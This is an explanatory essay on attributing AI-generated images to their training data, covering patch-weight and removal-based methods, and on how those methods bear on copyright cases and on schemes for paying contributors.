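The two answers for A differ because the collection also contains its duplicate, A′. Without A′, A would supply the whole output of 8.18, and removing A would leave only B and an output of 0, so both answers would be 8.18. A and A′ together supply 9, and removing both lowers the output by 9, so the two answers also agree for the pair.

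The amount supplied depends on the scale. On a scale of darkness instead of brightness, with black as 10 and white as 0, A supplies nothing and B supplies everything. The weights and the but-for effects stay the same size on either scale, so the weight of 0.45 summarizes A's part in the calculation better than the 4.5 units of brightness do.

A weight also measures how much the output would change if the patch were altered rather than removed. If A's middle pixel had a brightness of 12 instead of 10 and the weights stayed the same, the output would rise by 0.45 × 2, or 0.9. Researchers could test this in a real model by changing a feature of a training image, retraining, and checking whether the change appears in the output. If it did, that would be direct evidence that the feature passed from the training image to the output, though the test would take as much computation as a removal test.

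The example covers a single step, and the weights change as generation proceeds. Shang and colleagues found that at high noise, 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images worked about as well as the full collection, so no single image mattered much. At low noise, leaving out the closest image caused a large error. But a near-duplicate of that image can take its place. In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, the closest patch ends up with all the weight, so A could supply the finished pixel and A′ nothing, even though A′ would have supplied almost the same pixel without A.

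Close substitutes of this kind could also explain how two models drew nearly identical faces without sharing any training photographs.

### Attribution without access to the model

Niedoba and colleagues suggested that patch weights could help identify the training images that influenced a picture. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, turned the weights into an attribution method. It needs the generated picture and the training images, but not the model. It scores each training image as follows:

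1. Add noise to the finished picture, at five levels from step 100 to step 500 of 1,000.
2. Take the patch around each pixel and compute its weights over all the training patches, with the formula above.
3. For each patch of the picture, add up the 100 largest weights that belong to the training image.
4. Add these sums over the whole picture and average them over the five noise levels.

The method also compares the patches at half resolution and combines the two results, which helps it detect coarser structure. Because the scores come from patches, the method can show which part of a training image matched which part of the generated image.

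Zhao and colleagues tested it with the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The figures below are for generated pictures. (The scores for TRAK and D-TRAK are lower than those Zheng and colleagues reported for cars and horses, so they are comparable only within this table.)

| Method | Needs the model? | Cars and horses | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity search | No | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
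| Pixel similarity search | No | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Patch weights | No | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Patch weights did far better than the ordinary searches and came fairly close to D-TRAK, but all the correlations are low. Another test removed the 1,000 highest-ranked images from collections of 5,000, retrained the models, and regenerated 60 pictures from the same seeds. Removing the images chosen by patch weights changed the pictures more in pixel distance than removing D-TRAK's choices (a median of 8.43 against 7.68 for cars and horses, and 14.38 against 13.18 for faces), but D-TRAK's choices had a slightly larger effect when measured with CLIP. In one case, a car became something with the head and legs of a horse, while removing random images or CLIP's choices still left a car.

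These results show that patch weights carry some information about but-for effects, at least for large groups of images. Each test removed a fifth of the collection, so the results don't confirm that the individual weights are right.

The method also follows the theory less closely than its formula suggests. The theory computes weights from the noisy images that the model passes through during generation. Zhao and colleagues don't have those, so they add fresh noise to the finished image, and the score therefore measures resemblance to that image. They also chose the patch sizes and other settings that performed best on separate test images, and measuring that performance required retrained models. Someone with no access to a model would have to borrow these settings without knowing whether they suit it.

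### The same answer for every model

The method doesn't use the model, so it gives the same ranking for a given picture whichever model trained on the collection produced it. This seems wrong for a measure of influence, because one model might have memorised a barn photograph while another learned about barns from many photographs, and the two could still generate similar barns.

Zhao and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. One is that different models generalise in much the same way, so the ranking reflects a relationship between the data and the output that holds whatever the model. They write that their attribution scores stayed consistent across architectures and ways of training. But the scores are calculated without using the model, so they would stay consistent even if the models generalised differently. The reply depends on whether removing images truly has the same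 effects on different models, and their reported experiments used only one family of network, in two sizes and on different collections.

Niedoba and colleagues' 2026 comparison gives the reply some support. Two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with an $r^2$ of 0.93. If different networks learn nearly the same function from any given training set, removing images from that set should also change them in similar ways. But the effect of one image may be much smaller than the remaining disagreement between the networks, so this argument works better for large groups of images than for single ones.

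Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network on the same CelebA photographs. The version of their theory that lets patches come from any location best predicted one network's images, and the version that requires patches from the same location best predicted the other's. A patch showing an eye in an unusual position could therefore be a source for the first network but not for the second, and an attribution method that ignores the model can't make this distinction.

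The other reply is that attribution can have a broader meaning. Zhao and colleagues distinguish "parametric causality", meaning influence through a model's parameters, from "perceived similarity", which people use to judge what inspired a picture without knowing how it came about. They say that attribution in this broader sense applies equally to a picture by a neural network, a human artist or a natural process.

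That reply answers the objection by giving up the claim about a particular model. The scores then can't show that a generator learned from any of the listed images, as with any similarity search. The 2026 conference version of *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* is more cautious. Its abstract no longer describes the patterns as independent of any specific model, and its lay summary calls the scores "estimates of influence rather than proof of data use."

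## What copyright law and payment schemes need

To win a US copyright case over a generated picture, the owner of an earlier work has to prove that the picture derives from the work rather than resembling it by chance (copying in fact), and that it contains enough of the work's protected expression to infringe (substantial similarity). Copying in fact roughly corresponds to the but-for question, and substantial similarity roughly corresponds to the feature question.

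### Copying in fact

Owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so courts usually infer it from access and similarity. Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. The similarity must be hard to explain by coincidence, and if it is striking enough, a court may infer copying without separate proof of access. Independent creation is a complete defence, however alike the works are. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other.

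Copying in fact is a question about causes, though the but-for test would sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose an illustrator traces a photograph of a red barn while a nearly identical photograph by someone else lies on the same desk. Without the first photograph, the illustrator would have traced the second and produced much the same drawing. The illustrator still copied the first photograph, because copying in fact depends on where the drawing actually came from, regardless of what substitutes were available.

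A causal link to the training data isn't enough to prove infringement either. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which authors claimed that everything a language model wrote infringed the books it had trained on. A federal court dismissed that claim in 2024. Even if every book in the training data affected every output, a copyright owner would still have to show that a particular output resembles a particular work.

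### Which features count

US courts test substantial similarity in different ways. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* explains, courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, compare the two works objectively and then ask how an ordinary observer would respond to them. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, has asked whether the defendant took too much of what pleases an ordinary audience. Under either test, a copy can infringe without being exact.

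Copyright protects only some of an image's visual features. A photographer's particular choice of angle, framing and light may be protected expression, but nobody owns the idea of a red barn at dusk. Even if a method correctly traced every feature of a generated barn to its source, a court would still have to decide which of those features the photographer could own.

Style is the hardest case. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, argued that copyright sometimes covers it, contrary to what people often say. Sobel defined style as a combination of expressive choices that may qualify for protection together, even though each might be unprotectable alone. Broad categories such as anime remain free for anyone to use, but the style of the illustrator Hollie Mengert is a narrower example. In 2022, a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of Mengert's illustrations, and the resulting model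 drew new scenes with different compositions but the same overall look. Sobel thought an even-handed reading of the law could treat such a likeness as infringement, but stressed that this described current law and did not endorse it.

Sobel also found that courts regularly look across several of an owner's works to find protected expression. If that expression lies in 32 illustrations together, a test that removes one illustration at a time doesn't measure the effect of removing the expression.

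Stability AI is relying on the narrower view of style in a suit by EVOX Productions, which sells photographs of cars. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), EVOX says about 104,000 of its photographs were in the datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. Stability replied that EVOX was trying to protect a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. Accurate feature attribution wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because Stability could concede that the model learned the look entirely from EVOX and still argue that nobody owns the look.

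### Recognisable elements in EU law

Features also matter in EU law, but in a different way. In December 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on two disputes over copied furniture, *Mio* and *konektra*. The court explained in *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) that infringement depends on whether creative elements of the protected work reappear in a recognisable form, not on whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression. A claim like Mengert's, which rests on an overall likeness, would therefore probably be harder to win unless the artist could point to particular creative choices in the output.

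Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, objected that the court never said who must recognise the elements. An interior designer would see borrowings in a table that most customers would miss, and Rosati expected the problem to be no easier with AI outputs. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art* made the same criticism and added that the court took the recognisability approach from a case about sound recordings, which the law protects for different reasons. Attribution researchers therefore cannot yet say whether a copy-detection network, an ordinary viewer or an expert should decide that a feature has reappeared.

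The court also held that a work can't be refused protection merely because someone might create a similar object. Actual independent creation doesn't infringe, but a court has to establish that it happened. XLNC's *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection* calls independent creation a full defence if the defendant can demonstrate it convincingly. By analogy, a developer who shows that a counterfactual model trained without the work would have drawn the same picture has shown only that independent creation was possible, because the model that actually drew the picture did train on the work.

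English courts may not take the same approach. Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026) called the recognisability requirement new and potentially significant, and described the case as a reminder of how UK and EU copyright law have diverged since Brexit.

### Where but-for causation enters

The but-for test has a clearer role in deciding what an infringer should pay once the owner has proved infringement. Under section 504 of the US Copyright Act, owners can recover their losses caused by the infringement, along with any further profits of the infringer that are attributable to it. To calculate the loss, a court compares what the owner earned with what they would have earned without the infringement.

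That comparison removes the infringing act, not a training image. Suppose a magazine prints a generated near-copy of a photograph instead of paying the photographer's usual fee, so the photographer loses $500. If the training set contained other copies of the photograph, removing the photographer's file might not have changed the generated picture, and the magazine would still have avoided the fee.

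Owners who registered their work in time can choose statutory damages instead, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed. They don't have to prove any loss, so but-for causation may matter little.

Causation also matters to fair use, the US defence that allows some unlicensed copying, because one factor is how the copying affects the market for the work. Kaptur contrasts two rulings from June 2025 about language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the argument that training harms authors by flooding the market with competing works. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that this kind of harm would often decide the case, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument or gathered the evidence.

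Paul Melcher concluded in his Kaptur article that creators should stop building cases on resemblance and collect licensing records and price histories instead. This is sensible advice for showing market harm, which comes from generated pictures as a whole and doesn't require tracing any of them. But it goes too far for claims about a particular output, because the law requires resemblance, among other things, for those claims. Dai and Gifford's false attribution rate shows that the closest match is usually not a but-for cause of the output, but it doesn't show that the two pictures are dissimilar or that the similar parts are unprotected.

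### Does an unattributable picture refute access?

Dai and Gifford found that, with enough training data, removing any one image often leaves a generated picture almost unchanged. According to Kaptur, their study says that this offers a refutation of access. The argument appears to run as follows:

1. A defendant who had no access to a work can't have copied it.
2. A model trained without the work would have generated the same picture.
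3. The developer should therefore be in the same position as a defendant who had no access.

Kaptur reports that the study also describes how a company could use this. The company would generate many pictures, measure the counterfactual radius of each (the largest change that any single removal produces), and keep only those below some threshold. Dai told Yavuz that a company facing a lawsuit could also remove the disputed image and show that the output stays the same.

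The third step is the weak one. Access concerns whether the defendant was exposed to the work, and a developer who downloaded a painting and trained a model on it had access. That is true regardless of what the model would have done without the painting, just as the second photograph on the illustrator's desk doesn't change which one the illustrator traced.

A removal test can weaken the other half of the inference, from similarity to copying. Suppose a painter complains that a generated barn resembles one of their paintings, but a model that never trained on the painter's work draws the same barn. The resemblance is then poor evidence of copying, because it arises without the painting. Such resemblances can occur, as shown by the two models that drew nearly identical faces after training on separate sets of photographs. This defence is useful to a developer whose output shares only common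 features with a work, though it is better described as evidence of coincidence than as proof that the developer had no access to the work.

The defence works only if the test removes the work and not just one file. In the Hockney example, the output could stay the same because the model was still trained on parodies and reproductions that contain Hockney's expression.

The proposed filter has the same problem. Suppose a collection contains three copies of one photograph, and the model reproduces it almost exactly. If each file is a separate unit of removal, deleting any one leaves the other two, so the generated picture has a radius near zero and passes the filter. The filter would reject a near-copy of an obscure photograph that appears once but approve a near-copy of a famous one that appears many times. To avoid this, the company would have to find all copies of each work and treat them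 as one unit, and it would still need a separate check for similarity.

Copying for training is also a separate act from generating a picture. To train a model, a developer has to copy the images onto its own computers, whether or not they go on to affect any output. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants in the training cases concede that they made these copies and defend them as fair use. Yavuz points out that a company could successfully defend an output and still be liable for how it trained the model.

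The last objection is that the rule would reward developers for taking more. Because the counterfactual radius shrinks as the training set grows, a company could make its outputs harder to attribute by copying more people's work. Dai acknowledged the irony, telling Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." A defender could answer that a large collection of licensed or public-domain images would have the same effect, so the finding doesn't depend on unlicensed copying. The developer could also still be sued over training. If that training were not fair use, statutory damages for a million registered works would come to at least $750 million under the normal minimum. But if courts accepted both the fair-use defence for training and the refutation of access, nothing would offset the incentive to copy more.

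### Showing that an output is original

Gifford sees the finding as more favourable to developers. He told Gordon that the models are creative and produce new outputs instead of copying what they receive. He said that if those outputs have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data, this raises questions about fair use, whether the outputs could themselves be copyrighted, and how authors get paid. He said the industry has an obligation to revise models to show that their outputs don't derive from particular people or works, and he didn't consider this a loophole.

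Melcher wrote that this position needed more argument than it had received, and he objected to treating a model that nobody can trace as an achievement in compliance. A small radius shows that no single unit made an appreciable difference to the picture, but the picture may still contain someone's protected expression.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Gordon that if attribution worked, it would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. Because the study suggests that attribution will fail for the models people care about, he expects courts and technologists to need other ways of assessing copying. Two are already in use: examining what a company trained on, and testing whether its model can reproduce a work.

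### Training records

Developers' records can show whether they had access to a work, without any experiment on the model. In a suit by Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios, Midjourney has to hand over all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the data will go into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. Midjourney must include the captions and any embeddings it kept, along with a list of the contents. A named person, whom the studios' lawyers can question, must also provide a sworn declaration that Midjourney left nothing out.

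The studios can use such data to check for exact files and search for other copies of the same work, which an artist outside the company can't do. If they find a film still in the collection, Midjourney can hardly argue that the model had no access to it. But they can't tell from the records whether the still influenced a particular output, or whether the model memorised the still or was barely changed by it.

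### When a model contains a copy

The other approach is to test what a model has memorised. Grimmelmann summarised the definition that he and A. Feder Cooper propose on his blog, The Laboratorium (2024). A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorisation is narrower than influence, since most of what a model learns from an image would not let anyone reconstruct it.

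Diffusion models start from random noise, so a memorised picture might appear on some attempts and not others. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann compared this to a jukebox that plays the chosen song only some of the time. The song can still be inside when the jukebox fails to play it. They argued that, for a generative model, the chance of getting a near-exact copy has to be high enough to rule out coincidence.

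Lemley and Cooper argue that if a model contains a copy of a work, making or downloading the model is copying, even if nobody ever generates an infringing picture. Fair use might still excuse those copies. If the model contains only information from which it can assemble a copy on request, the output may infringe but the model probably doesn't. Lemley told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he wasn't sure which description was accurate. The answer could matter a great deal to developers, because copyright owners can ask a court to order infringing copies destroyed.

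Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a practical approach and find that a model contains a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Their main example is a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which produced a near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book (a 99.2% match) from a short snippet of its opening. They consider this approach unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley previously represented defendants in several of these cases, including Stability AI, and had no clients as of July 2026.

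Extraction is much better evidence than a similarity search, because a long or detailed match is very unlikely to arise by chance. It also works well for photographs that are duplicated in the training data, which single-file removal handles poorly. If a photograph appears a hundred times, the model is more likely to memorise it. Extraction can't identify which of the hundred files the model learned from, but the photograph's owner doesn't need to know that.

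The method works only for near-copies, but copying in the legal sense covers more than those. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) warns that researchers often fail to distinguish memorisation, a technical property of a model, from copying as a legal matter. Courts using technical evidence have also reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that appeared in its answers. The same month, the High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The cases involved different models and different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other.

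A law review draft excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025) argues that copyright owners should have to prove memorisation of their own works by producing an infringing output. The general likelihood that every large model memorises something would not be enough. This would protect developers from speculative claims, but it would put owners at a disadvantage when a company's filters block outputs that the underlying model could produce.

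### A but-for definition of infringement

Some computer scientists have tried to define infringement directly by what happens when a work is absent from training. Man, Wei and Chen, in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, presented such a definition at the AAAI conference in 2026. A model infringes a copyrighted image or concept $x$ if, for some relevant prompt $p$ and some set of pictures $A$,

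$$\Pr[G_D(p) \in A] \gg \Pr[G_{D \setminus \{x\}}(p) \in A].$$

The full model must be much more likely to produce pictures in $A$ than a model trained without $x$. A "concept" can cover several images, such as photographs of one building, which avoids some of the redundancy among individual files.

Since retraining is impractical, they simulate the presence and absence of a concept by fine-tuning. The method works on a model whose training data and original prompts are unknown, though it does need access to the model's parameters:

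1. Take the image under suspicion and identify its main concept, such as a person or building.
2. Collect several similar images.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model to learn those images and another to unlearn them.
4. Compare each copy's pictures with the original model's, using CLIP embeddings.
5. Adjust for how much fine-tuning changed pictures of unrelated subjects.

The score depends on the gap between the two copies. Man and colleagues found that this gap was larger for concepts they had labelled as infringed. They tested the method on 429 concepts with four image generators. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen infringed concept scores higher than a randomly chosen non-infringed one, so 0.5 is chance.

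| Generator | Faces | Buildings | Paintings | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| SANA | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The scores are well above chance, but they detect something closer to the model's familiarity with a concept than to infringement. The labels came from the concepts' sources, not from court rulings. A model may have learned an actor's face from thousands of photographs by different people, and copyright protects each photograph, not the face. A high score for the face can't show which photographer's creative expression the model copied, if any.

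The definition is also both broader and narrower than copyright law. It would count a large change in the output when a work is removed as infringement, even if the generated pictures shared no protected expression with that work. But if a model reproduced a painting that it could have learned equally well from other copies, removing the original would change nothing, so the definition would find no infringement of the original. A court would be unlikely to accept that result, because the owner's rights cover every copy of the painting.

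### Image-generator cases in late 2026

By late 2026, no court in the main US cases against image generators had decided whether particular outputs infringed particular images. The oldest case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is a class action that artists began in January 2023. Lemley and Cooper report that the court dismissed an early claim that the model was an infringing adaptation of everything it trained on. The artists' remaining copyright claims continue against all four defendants, Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In September 2026, the judge gave the artists more time for their expert evidence, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

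| Case | Issue related to attribution | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* (US) | Whether the models and their outputs infringe artists' work | Opening expert reports due in December 2026; hearing in September 2027; no trial date |
| *Disney v. Midjourney* (US) | What the models trained on | Court has approved the transfer of training data |
| *EVOX v. Stability AI* (US) | Whether a photographic "look" is protected | Motions to dismiss due for a hearing in January 2027 |
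| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (England) | Whether the model is an infringing copy | On appeal |

Getty lost in the High Court and took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

The expert reports in *Andersen* could give a US court its first chance to weigh removal tests against similarity evidence for images. The EVOX case also raises a question of causation, because Stability argues that its users, not the company, generate the outputs. Even a picture that clearly derives from a photograph might therefore not make Stability liable. By contrast, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for text responses from its Gemini model that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

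### Dividing a payment

A payment scheme has to divide a fixed amount of money among the people whose work went into the model, so their shares have to add up to that amount. Unlike a court, it doesn't have to decide whether anyone infringed.

Single removal doesn't provide such shares. In the red barn examples, a payment scheme based on it would pay nothing for three interchangeable photographs and twice the available amount for two photographs that the model needs together.

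Scaling the effects so that they add up to 100% doesn't solve this. If the three photographs' effects are exactly zero, there is nothing to scale. In practice, randomness in training would produce small nonzero effects, perhaps 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001. Scaling would then divide a $12 payment into $3, $6 and $3, so one photographer would earn twice as much as each of the others by chance. Attribution decay makes this more likely in large models, where most single effects are small compared with the noise.

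Shapley values add up to the total being divided, but they take a lot of computation to estimate and depend on whether the scheme counts files, works or people. Similarity shares, such as those Wang, Efros and colleagues calculated from embeddings, also add up and take very little computation. A scheme based on them would pay the people whose images look most like the output, whether or not the model learned anything from those images.

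### Paying for use or for inclusion

Schemes can avoid the problem by paying people for having images in the training set instead of for their influence on each generated picture. In 2023, Adobe paid a bonus to contributors to its stock library whose images it had used to train Firefly, its image generator. The amount depended on how many of a contributor's images Adobe had used and how many times those images had been licensed over a year. Shutterstock, another stock-image company, said in 2022 that it would share revenue from selling training datasets with contributors, in proportion to how much of their content the datasets contained.

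Both formulas rely on records of what went into the training set, and Adobe added sales as a measure of value. Neither measures but-for effects or visual features. These payments are easy to calculate, and contributors can check them if the company discloses the counts and the formula. They also remain possible no matter how much attribution decays, because they don't depend on tracing outputs to training images.

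But the payments may have little to do with what the generator's customers want. Suppose a company shares $1,000 between a photographer with 900 ordinary street scenes in the training set and an illustrator with 100 distinctive drawings. Paying per file gives the photographer $900 and the illustrator $100, even if most customers use the generator to imitate the illustrator. It also encourages people to upload many near-identical images. Basing payments partly on licence sales reduces that incentive, but rewards images that sold well as ordinary stock photographs, which may not be the ones that influenced the model most.

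Bria, a company that trains image generators on licensed pictures, has said it pays data owners according to their influence on what its models generate. Contributors would need to know how such a company defines influence. If it means resemblance, the payments may reward images that look like the output but had little effect on it. If it means that the output would have been different without the image, the company should be able to show that removing the highly paid images and retraining changes the generated pictures more than removing random ones does. Even a scheme that passed this test might divide money poorly among individuals, because such tests remove hundreds or thousands of images at a time.

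Melcher argued in Kaptur that any workable record has to exist before training begins. He recommended lists of what each dataset contains, signed records of what a company licensed or took, and credentials attached to the image files. He reasoned that a finished model doesn't hold information about which images produced which output, so neither outsiders nor the developer can recover it later. He applied this argument to every proposed form of compensation, including royalty pools and payments for each item used.

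Records of this kind are enough for a scheme that pays artists for the inclusion of their images in the training set. A scheme that pays for use also needs evidence of which training images affected a picture. A developer could also prepare for this before training, by assigning all of an artist's images to the same components of an ensemble or giving them a shared hidden mark. The developer could later remove those components to test what the ensemble generates without that artist's work. The mark would provide a signal for dividing payments, but it wouldn't prove that the artist's work was necessary for the picture.

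A scheme could also base payments on what users ask for. If an artist agreed to let a generator imitate their style, the company could pay them a fee whenever a user put the artist's name in a prompt. This would require only a log of prompts, and each fee would correspond to a choice the user made. But it would miss users who described the style without naming the artist, and it would pay nothing to the many other people whose pictures were used to train the model.
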